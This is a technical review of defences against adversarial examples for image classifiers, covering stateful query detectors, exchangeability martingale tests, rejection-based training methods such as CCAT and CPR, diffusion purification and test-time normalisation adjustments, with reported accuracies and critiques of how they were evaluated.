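An attacker who can only send images to a system and see its answers usually has to send many slightly different versions of the same image. Stateful detectors store earlier queries and look for such series. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that informed attackers evaded two earlier stateful detectors, with success rates of 37% to 100%. Its own detector stopped all six of the same adaptive attacks within about three queries on average. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that one adaptive attack still succeeded against its detector, but only by adding a lot of visible noise. The paper argues that any other evasion would need similar noise, but one attack is limited evidence for that claim. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues) points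 out that these detectors are not designed for attacks that need no queries. An attacker can prepare an image on a different network and send it once, which leaves no series to detect.

Another approach tests whether the stream as a whole has changed. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering is equally probable, as with images drawn independently from one source. The test gives each new image a strangeness score and calculates its p-value, which is the share of images so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange as it is. With ties broken at random, the p-values of an exchangeable stream are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

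*WATCH* (2025) describes the next step as gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread, for example by multiplying the wealth by $2(1-p)$ after each image. On an exchangeable stream this factor averages 1, so the bettor expects no profit. If attacked images keep producing p-values of 0.1, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.8 each time and passes 100 after eight images. By Ville's 1939 theorem, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 on an exchangeable stream is at most 1%, however long the stream runs. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate, by contrast, keeps raising false alarms.

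Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025), in *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, used such a test on a sequence of images to detect those made by three standard attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) adds an alarm that sounds only when the wealth stays high. An older test, in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), needed groups of 10 to 100 images to detect that some were adversarial.

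These methods suit sustained attacks better than rare ones. With the bet above, the wealth typically shrinks by about a quarter after each clean image. If only one image in a thousand is adversarial, almost no wealth is left when it arrives. A more cautious bet loses less on clean images but gains less from attacked ones. An alarm doesn't identify which image was adversarial, and a new camera or a change in the weather can also trigger one.

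The test can also miss very large changes. Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated pairs of numbers whose strangeness score depended only on how well the second number fitted the first. Moving the average pair from (0, 0) to (2, 2) drove the wealth above $10^{255}$, but moving it to (20, 10) had no effect because the second number still fitted the first exactly as well as before. Adding a score based on the Mahalanobis distance revealed this change, but the combined score could still miss others. Szabadváry notes that an attacker who knows the score might be able to design such a change, and leaves open when this is possible.

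The limit on false alarms also depends on the clean scores being exchangeable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions whether this holds when the monitored network adapts during use and produces the scores itself. Its scores could drift as it learns, even without an attack.

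## Can a network be trained to decline inputs it may get wrong?

A system that can decline to answer only has to judge whether its own label is likely to be right, not whether the image is clean or adversarial. For an ordinary network the two questions are nearly the same, because almost every attack within the budget succeeds. They differ for an adversarially trained network. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that such networks classify more than half of adversarial CIFAR-10 images correctly. A detector that flagged all of these images would discard many correct answers, and it would still accept the clean images that the network gets wrong. Pang and colleagues therefore aim to reject misclassified inputs, whether they are clean or adversarial.

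### Which rejections count as errors?

Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of images that meet Tramèr's two conditions: the system labels the clean image correctly, and no attack within the budget makes it accept a wrong label. Rejecting a clean image therefore counts as an error.

This protects only the exact original image. A system could accept that image, reject every slightly different version and still get a perfect score. An attacker could then make it reject any image by changing the pixels imperceptibly. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to take over. They therefore count the rejection of small changes as an error too. For a budget $\epsilon$ and a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, their measure counts the system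 $f$ as successful on an image $x$ with label $y$ if

$$f(x')=y \ \text{ for every } x'\in B(x,\alpha\epsilon), \quad\text{and}\quad f(x'')\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every } x''\in B(x,\epsilon),$$

where $\bot$ stands for rejection. With a budget of 8/255 and $\alpha=0.25$, for example, the system must correctly label every version of the image altered by up to 2/255, but may reject larger changes. At $\alpha=0$ the measure is Tramèr's. At $\alpha=1$ every rejection within the budget is an error, so it is ordinary robust accuracy.

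The penalty for rejecting an image can also decrease gradually as the size $r$ of the change grows, for instance as $(1-r/\epsilon)^t$. With $t=2$ and the same budget, the penalty is 0.56 for rejecting an image altered by 2/255 and 0.06 for rejecting one altered by 6/255, while the penalty for accepting a wrong label is always 1. Chen and colleagues define the total robust loss as the highest penalty an attacker can cause on each image, averaged over all images.

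### Lowering confidence as the perturbation grows

Ordinary adversarial training asks for high confidence in the correct class everywhere within the budget and gives the network no guidance outside it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead trained the network to become less confident as a perturbation grows, so that a simple confidence threshold could reject attacked images. Their method, CCAT, replaces the label of an attacked image with a mixture:

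$$\tilde y = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\,u, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}.$$

Here $e_y$ gives the correct class a probability of 1, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the target confidence in the correct class is 100% for a clean image, 41% when the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, and 10% when it uses half.

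In CCAT, half of each mini-batch is clean, and the other half comes from an attack that searches for the highest confidence in any wrong class. CCAT does not start from an adversarially trained classifier. After training, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

An example shows why this could protect clean accuracy. Suppose two images with different labels are exactly one perturbation budget apart. Each is then a permitted perturbation of the other, so adversarial training forces the network to misclassify one of them. A network trained with CCAT can label both correctly and have low confidence on the images between them.

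The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 after rejection, counting only images for which the network accepts at least one version. An image counts as an error if any attack makes the network accept a wrong label. The $\ell_0$ budget limits how many pixels the attacker can change. All three networks were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.03, but the TRADES network is much larger than the other two.

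| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, half clean images | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TRADES, larger network | 13.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% | 36.9% |
| CCAT | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |

CCAT made fewer errors than the adversarially trained network on clean images and against the unfamiliar $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ attacks, but slightly more against the attack it was trained on. It also rejected all the images an attacker had made by starting from random noise and raising the network's confidence, while the adversarially trained network accepted 75% of them.

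However, attacks on CCAT were unreliable. On SVHN, the best single run of an attack caused an error rate of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together caused 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took this as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack, but it could also mean that the attacks missed weaknesses. Chen and colleagues later tried several step sizes for a similar attack. On SVHN, with perturbations of up to 16/255, CCAT's robust accuracy with rejection was 62.3% under the original PGD attack and 9.1% under theirs. Chen and colleagues did not re-test the $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ results.

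CCAT also rejects images with very small changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.50% robust accuracy with rejection at a budget of 0.4. But Chen and colleagues could make it reject 99.30% of the images by changing pixel values by at most 0.02, about 5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The training target probably explains much of this, because with a training budget of 0.3 the target confidence falls to 55% at a perturbation of 0.02.

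### Estimating whether the label is right

Pang and colleagues keep the usual goal of adversarial training and add a second output that estimates whether the predicted label is correct. The ideal quantity to estimate is true confidence, their term for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. When ordinary confidence, the probability the classifier gives to its own choice, exceeds one half, true confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If the label is correct, true confidence equals ordinary confidence and so also exceeds one half. True confidence is below one half for a wrong label, because the correct class can get at most the remaining probability.

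At test time nobody knows the correct class, so the network has to estimate true confidence. Write $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $p_{\hat y}(x)$ for its probability. The second output, $A(x)$, is a number between 0 and 1, and the system rejects an image when the rectified confidence

$$R(x)=p_{\hat y}(x)\,A(x)$$

is too low. Training brings $R(x)$ close to the true confidence $p_y(x)$. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat 70% for dog and 25% for cat. The ideal $A(x)$ is $0.25/0.70 = 0.36$, which lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.25. Had the picture shown a dog, the ideal $A(x)$ would be 1 and the score would stay at 0.70.

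An imperfect estimate can also separate right from wrong answers. If $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value and ordinary confidence exceeds $1/(2-\xi)$, then $R(x)$ is above one half when the label is correct and below one half when it is wrong. With $\xi=0.2$, the error in $A(x)$ may be up to 0.1 and confidence must exceed about 0.56. But checking the error requires the correct label, and an attacker can look for images on which the estimate is wrong. The theorem therefore explains why the method could work, but it doesn't guarantee any particular answer.

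The classifier and the second output share most of their layers and train together on adversarial inputs, so the method does not need an already trained robust classifier. Pang and colleagues tested it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, setting the threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images and measuring accuracy on the images the system accepted. Under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 58.21% with rectified confidence and 57.30% with ordinary confidence. In a separate test with ten steps, accuracy was 88.75% with true confidence and 57.23% with ordinary confidence. The learned estimate therefore captures only a small part of the gain that a perfect estimate would give.

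The same comparison included detectors built from the statistics of a network's internal features. One of these models each class as a Gaussian, with a covariance shared across classes. On an adversarially trained network at 8/255, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.461, slightly worse than guessing, while ordinary confidence reached 0.768. This adds to the evidence that feature distances can become uninformative after adversarial training, although the detectors here had to recognise mistakes rather than attacks.

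Pang and colleagues also report a much larger gain under AutoAttack, from 48.62% accuracy on all images to 84.32% on accepted ones. This figure is misleading as a measure of robustness. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so the system mostly had to distinguish unaltered images it had classified correctly from altered images it had misclassified. AutoAttack also targeted only the classifier, not the rejection rule. When Pang and colleagues attacked both together, their method still did better than the alternatives, but the scores were much closer to those under PGD.

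### Rejecting images close to a decision boundary

Chen and colleagues start from a finished classifier, trained with ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, and leave its weights unchanged. Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), works as follows:

1. Classify the image.
2. Run PGD from the image within a small radius $\rho$, searching for a version with a different label.
3. Reject the image if the label changes, and otherwise return the original label.

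This is a fast, approximate version of the detector that Tramèr builds from a robust classifier, with a smaller search radius. If the search were exact, a geometric argument would give its effect. To make the system accept a wrong label, an attacker must push the image more than $\rho$ past a decision boundary, because the system rejects anything closer. To make it reject an image, the attacker only has to bring the image within $\rho$ of a boundary. For problems with two classes, Chen and colleagues prove that the robust accuracy with rejection at $\alpha$ is at least the original classifier's robust accuracy at the budget

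$$\epsilon' = \max\{\alpha\epsilon+\rho,\ \epsilon-\rho\}.$$

Suppose the attacker's budget is 8/255, the rejection radius is 2/255, and an image lies 6/255 from the nearest boundary. The attacker can push it at most 2/255 past the boundary, where the system rejects it. Changes of less than 4/255 leave it more than 2/255 from the boundary, so the system still labels it correctly.

On MNIST, adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 gave 0% robust accuracy at 0.4. Adding CPR with a radius of 0.1 raised robust accuracy with rejection to 90.4%, as one would expect if the radius extends the protected range from 0.3 to 0.4. But an attacker can easily force rejections. At the original budget of 0.3, when all rejections counted as errors, robust accuracy was at most 12.3%, compared with 84.7% for the same classifier without a rejection rule. If the penalty for a rejection falls linearly as the perturbation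 grows, CPR's total robust loss on MNIST is 0.295, worse than the 0.117 from a simple confidence threshold.

On CIFAR-10 the radius was only about 1.4/255, because a larger one would have rejected too many clean images. Every test image needs ten PGD steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, plus two passes for the predictions.

### An extra class with certified bounds

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, added an abstain class $a$ to the network's outputs and trained the network so that they could prove its robustness. For an image with label $y$, the proof has to show that no wrong class scores higher than both $y$ and $a$ on any version of the image within the budget. The network then either gives the correct label or abstains on every such version.

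Checking every version of an image separately is impossible, so the method uses interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could choose, then calculates, layer by layer, the range each activation could take. These ranges include every possible value but are often too wide. If two activations each range from 0.4 to 0.6, the method assigns their difference a range from −0.2 to 0.2, even if the two are always equal. The errors grow with depth, so some robust images fail the test.

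Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe the training objective as a sum of three losses:

$$\max_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) + \lambda_1 \max_{\delta}\min\big\{L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y),\,L(f_\theta(x+\delta),a)\big\} + \lambda_2\, L(f_\theta(x),y).$$

The middle term is low when the network classifies the attacked image correctly or abstains. The last term keeps the network from abstaining on clean images. During training, upper bounds from interval propagation replace the two maxima. The network learns all its outputs together and does not start from an adversarially trained classifier.

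On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network classified 44.4% of clean images correctly, and its guaranteed robust accuracy with rejection was about 36.4%. At 16/255, the figures were 33.6% and 32.1%. No attack within the budget can invalidate these guarantees, but a network that gets more than half of clean images wrong has few practical uses.

A single abstain class may have to cover very different attacked images, so Baharlouei and colleagues tried several. Without further changes, the network used only a few of them, and it did worse with ten than with one. A penalty for unused classes corrected this, and guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than five points. In one comparison with larger networks, the robust error at 8/255 fell from 63.63% to 60.29%, while clean accuracy fell from 44.4% to 43.56%. The paper presents both error figures as PGD success rates, but 63.63% is the certified error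 that Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported, so the comparison may mix certified error with PGD success rate.

### The four methods under the same attacks

Chen and colleagues compared all four approaches on ResNet-20 with attacks adapted to each. To train the network with an abstain class, they used PGD instead of interval bounds, so that version has no guarantees. For the other methods with a rejection rule, they set the rule to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. "Confidence" in the table means a threshold on ordinary confidence. In the fifth column, rejecting an image altered by up to 0.8/255 also counts as an error.

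| Method | Clean images rejected | Accuracy on accepted clean images | Robust accuracy with rejection, 8/255 | Same, small changes count | Robust accuracy with rejection, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0.0% | 84.84% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, confidence | 13.00% | 90.55% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 10.5% |
| CCAT | 9.12% | 93.18% | 27.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
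| Rectified confidence | 12.09% | 89.36% | 48.8% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Abstain class, trained with PGD | 2.07% | 88.13% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 9.57% | 89.05% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.57% | 86.30% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

Rectified confidence did no better than an ordinary threshold here. The abstain class made almost no difference either. Its total robust loss stayed the same regardless of how heavily rejections counted. This suggests that an attacker could hardly ever trigger the abstain output and that the network behaved much like an ordinary robust classifier. CCAT's score fell to zero in the fifth column because a change smaller than one step on the 0–255 scale could make it reject or misclassify every test image.

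A rejection rule that catches more clean mistakes does not necessarily resist attacks better. Judging by the reported figures for the ordinary adversarially trained network, the confidence threshold rejected nearly half of the misclassified clean images and CPR about a third. But the threshold raised robust accuracy by only 2.4 points, compared with 9.1 for CPR. An attacker can evade the threshold by finding an image on which the network is confidently wrong, whereas evading CPR requires an image whose whole neighbourhood gets the same wrong label.

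The CPR results pass Tramèr's check, because existing classifiers do much better than 57.1% at half the budget. The TRADES version scored 61.5% under AutoAttack alone, so the attacks designed for CPR exposed further weaknesses. Still, Chen and colleagues designed all those attacks themselves, trained each network once and measured robustness on only 1,000 images. Their base classifiers are also weak by current standards. Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 74.97% under AutoAttack without rejecting any inputs. CPR could be added to such a classifier too, but it would require ten extra gradient steps per image.

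### A second network that checks the first

In these methods, the network that decides when to reject also supplies the label, so robustness usually lowers clean accuracy. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a separate network for each task. A classifier $f$, trained in the ordinary way and then frozen, supplies the label. A second network, the verifier $g$, starts as a copy of $f$ and is trained to predict whether the label can be trusted. This resembles a network with a clean and a robust branch in which the clean branch always supplies the label and the robust branch can reject it.

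The verifier needs training images that are difficult for both networks. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure picks a wrong class $r$ and uses seven steps of PGD to search within 8/255 for

$$\tilde x \approx \arg\min_{z\in B(x,\epsilon)} \Big[L(f(z),r) - L(g(z),y) + 0.05\,G(z,r)\Big].$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct one. The last term, $G$, makes the classifier's internal activations resemble those of a genuine image of class $r$.

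To compute $G$, the method stores an activation signature for each class. It selects up to 256 of the classifier's late-layer activations that best distinguish genuine images of that class from images attacked to look like it, and records the typical value and spread of each. $G$ is low when an image is about the same distance from each class's signature as genuine images of class $r$ are.

The verifier then learns from the clean image and the difficult one together:

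$$L(g(x),y) + 1.5\,L(g(\tilde x),y) + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_f(x)\,\|\,p_g(x)\big),$$

where $p_f(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the two networks' class probabilities. The middle term teaches it to recover the correct label from an attacked image, as in adversarial training. The KL term keeps it close to the original classifier on clean images.

At test time the system no longer uses the signatures. It runs each network once and computes a rejection score of the same form as Han and colleagues' detector uses,

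$$s(x) = 1 - p_{g,\hat y}(x),$$

where $\hat y$ is the classifier's label and $p_{g,\hat y}(x)$ the probability that the verifier gives to it. Each class has its own threshold, the value that 5% of held-out clean images with that predicted label exceed.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 93.4% accurate on the clean images used to test the detector, and the verifier was 85.7% accurate. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 7.7% of these images, but the system rejected only about 5.6% of clean images. This is possible because the system accepts an image despite a disagreement if the verifier gives the classifier's label enough probability. This tolerance also makes the system easier to attack.

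Under PGD directed at both networks, the rejection score had an AUROC of 0.791. With one threshold for all classes, set to give 5% false positives, the verifier caught 38.8% of the successful attacks on the classifier. With the separate thresholds, it caught 42.8% and let 57.2% pass. Two other $\ell_\infty$ attacks that the verifier had not trained on gave almost the same results, with 57.5% and 57.1% passing.

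Tramèr's lower bound implies that the system's robust accuracy with rejection is at least about 30%. That is roughly half the robust accuracy of the best CPR system, but the classifier keeps nearly all of its clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and Vashagh and Razavi-Far used targeted attacks.

The protection is much weaker against the unfamiliar $\ell_2$ attack, which makes larger changes. With this attack, 95.6% of successful attempts on the CIFAR-10 classifier passed the verifier.

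The signatures turned out to weaken detection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the same verifier with and without them, using three random seeds on CIFAR-10.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, with signatures | AUROC, without | Attacks that passed, with signatures | Attacks that passed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.791 | 0.832 | 57.2% | 51.1% |
| AutoAttack with further PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.792 | 0.834 | 57.1% | 50.8% |
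| C&W, $\ell_2$ | 0.645 | 0.657 | 95.6% | 95.4% |

Results on SVHN and with a different architecture, DenseNet121, followed the same pattern. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images, but the classifier supplies the label, so the verifier's clean accuracy affects users only through false alarms, which the thresholds already hold near 5%. On this evidence, the simpler version is better. Training on attacks that target the verifier matters far more. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it reduced the share of attacks that passed from 99.8% to 53.8%.

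## Can the input or the network be adjusted at test time instead?

Rejecting a suspicious image leaves it without a label. A system can instead try to undo a possible attack by changing the image before classification or by changing the network that classifies it. If it does this for every image, it does not need to detect which ones are adversarial, but its accuracy on clean images can fall.

### Purification with a diffusion model

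A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classifying them. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image.
2. Run the diffusion model from that noise level back to zero, which produces a new, noise-free image.
3. Classify the new image with an ordinary network.

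For an image $x$ and random noise $z$ with a standard deviation of 1, the noisy image is

$$\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z ,$$

where $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises from 0 to 1. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha=0.9$. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows on this scale. It drowns out the perturbation but leaves large shapes visible. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise steadily reduces the difference between the distributions of clean and attacked images.

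Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the image, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains. Nie and colleagues saw both effects on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell steadily as they added noise, from 91.03% at a level of 0.075 to 89.02% at 0.1. Robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a noise level of 0.075 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 0.1 for $\ell_2$ attacks, and 0.15 for an attack that slightly warps the image. An ordinary network of the same design, WideResNet-28-10, classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, so purification lowers clean accuracy by about four to six points.

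At a noise level of 0.1, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best adversarially trained network of that design in their comparison reached 65.24%. Later tests did not support this advantage. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack that follows the gradient through every purification step and averages it over many random runs. DiffPure had 90.49% clean accuracy but only 45.83% robust accuracy under this attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes that later experiments showed the original gains were overestimated.

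In the original paper, Nie and colleagues found that removing the noise deterministically rather than randomly lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. In the stricter test, a similar change lowered robust accuracy only from 45.83% to 41.21%. Most of the apparent benefit of random denoising therefore probably came from making the original attack less effective.

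DiffPure gives a network some robustness without adversarial training, and it does not depend on the type of attack. But the most robust adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has higher clean and robust accuracy. Purification is also slow, and Nie and colleagues consider it unsuitable for real-time use.

### Nine adaptive defences under stricter tests

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative calculation for each test image. Some change the image, and others change the network's weights or activations. The table shows the eight tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column compares the network's time to classify an image with and without the defence.

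| What the defence does | Robust accuracy, reported | Robust accuracy, re-tested | Network without the defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then removes it with an energy-based model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Makes the predictions for two distorted copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Changes the image by one step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
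| Makes the features of distorted copies agree | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Perturbs the image to weaken its current label | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Strengthens the current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Changes the image to lower a detector's score | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Passes the features through a stable extra layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

Every original paper had overestimated its defence. Four of the defences weakened an already robust network, and none improved much on adversarial training. The largest gain, from 0.0% to 33.7%, came from purifying images for a network that had not been adversarially trained. Adversarial training would have made that network more robust without slowing it down.

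The defence AID-Purifier uses a detector without a threshold. It changes every image to lower the detector's score, so it doesn't have to decide whether an input is adversarial. However, the system still depends on that score. An attack on the whole system reduced its robust accuracy to 5.5 points below that of the network alone.

Many of the original figures were too high because researchers had attacked the network alone and then passed the resulting images through the defence. This method is especially misleading with AutoAttack, which leaves an image unchanged when it fails to fool the network. The defence that makes the features of distorted copies agree had a robust accuracy of 67.0% on AutoAttack's images, 63.9% when unsuccessful perturbations were kept, and 58.4% when the attack targeted the full defence.

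Croce and colleagues recommend comparing a defence with the same network without it, using both attacks on the full system and attacks that need no gradients. The attacks also have to account for any randomness in the defence. An attack designed to break the defence should be stronger than a standard one, and if it isn't, it is probably not a good attack.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

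A cheaper adjustment is to replace the stored means and variances in batch normalisation layers. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, did this in adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. If $\mu_T$ and $s_T$ are the statistics from training and $\mu_t$ and $s_t$ those of the incoming test batch, each layer uses

$$\mu=\rho\,\mu_t+(1-\rho)\,\mu_T,\qquad s=\rho\,s_t+(1-\rho)\,s_T .$$

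With $\rho=0$ the network works as usual, and with $\rho=1$ it relies entirely on the test batch. The other weights stay the same.

Recomputing the statistics helped most against random noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, it raised the accuracy of a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 0.4% to 44.9%. Under adversarial attack at 4/255 (one table in the paper gives 8/255 for the same result), accuracy rose from 34.2% to 41.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.8%. A network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks gained only 1.6 points under attack.

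The gains under attack are uncertain. The statistics change with the images, so the attack had to approximate them, and Nandy and colleagues did this using randomly perturbed batches instead of the attacked batch. An attack that used the true statistics might have been stronger. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with dual batch normalisation also raise doubt, because recalculating the robust branch's statistics from clean images hardly changed its robustness.

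*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* reports a larger gain for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. At a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, using statistics from the test batch raised accuracy under PGD from 23.1% to 46.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. But a strong attack should reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero at this budget, so this PGD attack was probably too weak to give a reliable result.

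### Single images, mixed batches and hostile batches

Recomputed statistics need a fairly large batch. Under the same random noise, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network of Nandy and colleagues was 11.5% accurate with batches of 8 images (the smallest size they tested), 41.4% with 64 and 44.8% with 512. With a single image and $\rho=1$, the statistics would come only from the positions in that image, so batch normalisation would become instance normalisation, which the network had not used in training.

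Nandy and colleagues also assumed that all the images in a batch come from the same distribution. If a share $q$ of the batch is adversarial, a layer computes

$$\mu=(1-q)\mu_c+q\mu_a,\qquad \sigma^2=(1-q)\sigma_c^2+q\sigma_a^2+q(1-q)(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2 ,$$

where the subscripts $c$ and $a$ stand for clean and adversarial images. In the earlier example, the clean activations had mean 0 and variance 1, the adversarial ones had mean 1 and variance 3, and an equal mixture gave statistics that suited neither kind. If only one image in a hundred is adversarial, the layer gets a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 1.03. These are almost the clean statistics, so the adversarial image gets practically no correction. The method therefore works best when an attacker alters the whole batch, which is also when a test for a changed distribution would work best.

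An attacker who controls part of a batch can also affect other people's images. The images used to do this need not look normal or stay within any budget. Suppose the attacker's 8 images in a batch of 64 have activations averaging 10 in some channel, while the other 56 average 0, and both groups have a variance of 1. The batch then has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so someone else's image with an activation of 1 gets a normalised value of −0.07 instead of 1. A smaller $\rho$ limits the damage but also the benefit of adapting. Croce and colleagues say that an evaluation may have to consider attackers who control one image or a whole batch, but they do not measure how much the extra control helps.

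Computing the statistics in advance avoids these problems, because a small or adversarial batch cannot distort fixed statistics. Nandy and colleagues calculated the statistics once from images with random noise, froze them, and used randomised smoothing to certify each image. The network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had a certified accuracy of 36.4% on 500 ImageNet images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0. The robust network of Horváth and colleagues reached 42.2% at that radius, so the result is respectable for a network not trained for smoothing.

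None of these adjustments removes the need to choose between a clean and a robust branch. Zhang and colleagues found that no choice of statistics made the clean branch of a dual network robust, because its scales and offsets were unsuitable.

### Statistics from a second network

The Adaptive Batch Normalisation Network of Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, takes its statistics from another model. Each input passes through a target network, which supplies the label, and through a frozen substitute network that has already learned from a different, larger dataset. Suppose the target's activations have mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and the substitute's have $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$. The layer changes an activation $a$ in the target network to

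$$a' = \gamma_s\left(\sigma_s\,\frac{a-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}+\mu_s\right)+\beta_s .$$

This replaces the target's mean and spread with the substitute's. The scale $\gamma_s$ and offset $\beta_s$ also depend on the substitute's features. The target trains only on clean images and learns to work with the substitute's statistics. Because these statistics come from the same input, the method needs neither a label for the input type nor a batch of similar images.

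The table compares the method with adversarial training. The video dataset is UCF-101, and the adversarially trained video network also has a component that removes perturbations from its features.

| Data and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No defence | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 83.3% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Statistics from a second network | 87.5% | 31.5% |
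| Videos, 1/255 | No defence | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Videos, 1/255 | Adversarial training | 62.0% | 58.6% |
| Videos, 1/255 | Statistics from a second network | 68.3% | 43.4% |

The second network has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than adversarial training. It was also more accurate when the attacker pasted an adversarial rectangle onto the video, at 24.4% compared with 13.6%. Training takes about a quarter as much computation as adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but every test input has to pass through two networks.

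Lo and Patel expect the substitute's statistics to stay fairly clean because an attack concentrates on the target network. But the substitute also receives the altered image, so an attacker can target both. Lo and Patel's attack had access to the whole system, as Croce and colleagues recommend, but it took only five steps. Without results from AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack, 31.5% may be far too high.

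### Counterattacks and averages over shifted images

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies an image by comparing its embedding (a list of numbers that represents it) with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a test-time counterattack that leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a second perturbation to the image to push its embedding away from where it started. If an attack has moved the embedding to the wrong place, this may undo some of the damage.

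Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the counterattack on ImageNet in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*. CLIP with the counterattack had 49.34% clean accuracy and 38.49% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. Another test-time defence for the same model had only 18.76% robust accuracy but kept 58.65% clean accuracy, which suggests that the counterattack lowers accuracy on clean images by at least nine points.

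This is a mild test by the standards of Croce and colleagues, because the budget is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10 and Lao and colleagues do not report an attack designed to survive the counterattack. One of the nine older defences also perturbed each image to weaken its current label, and it made a robust network slightly worse.

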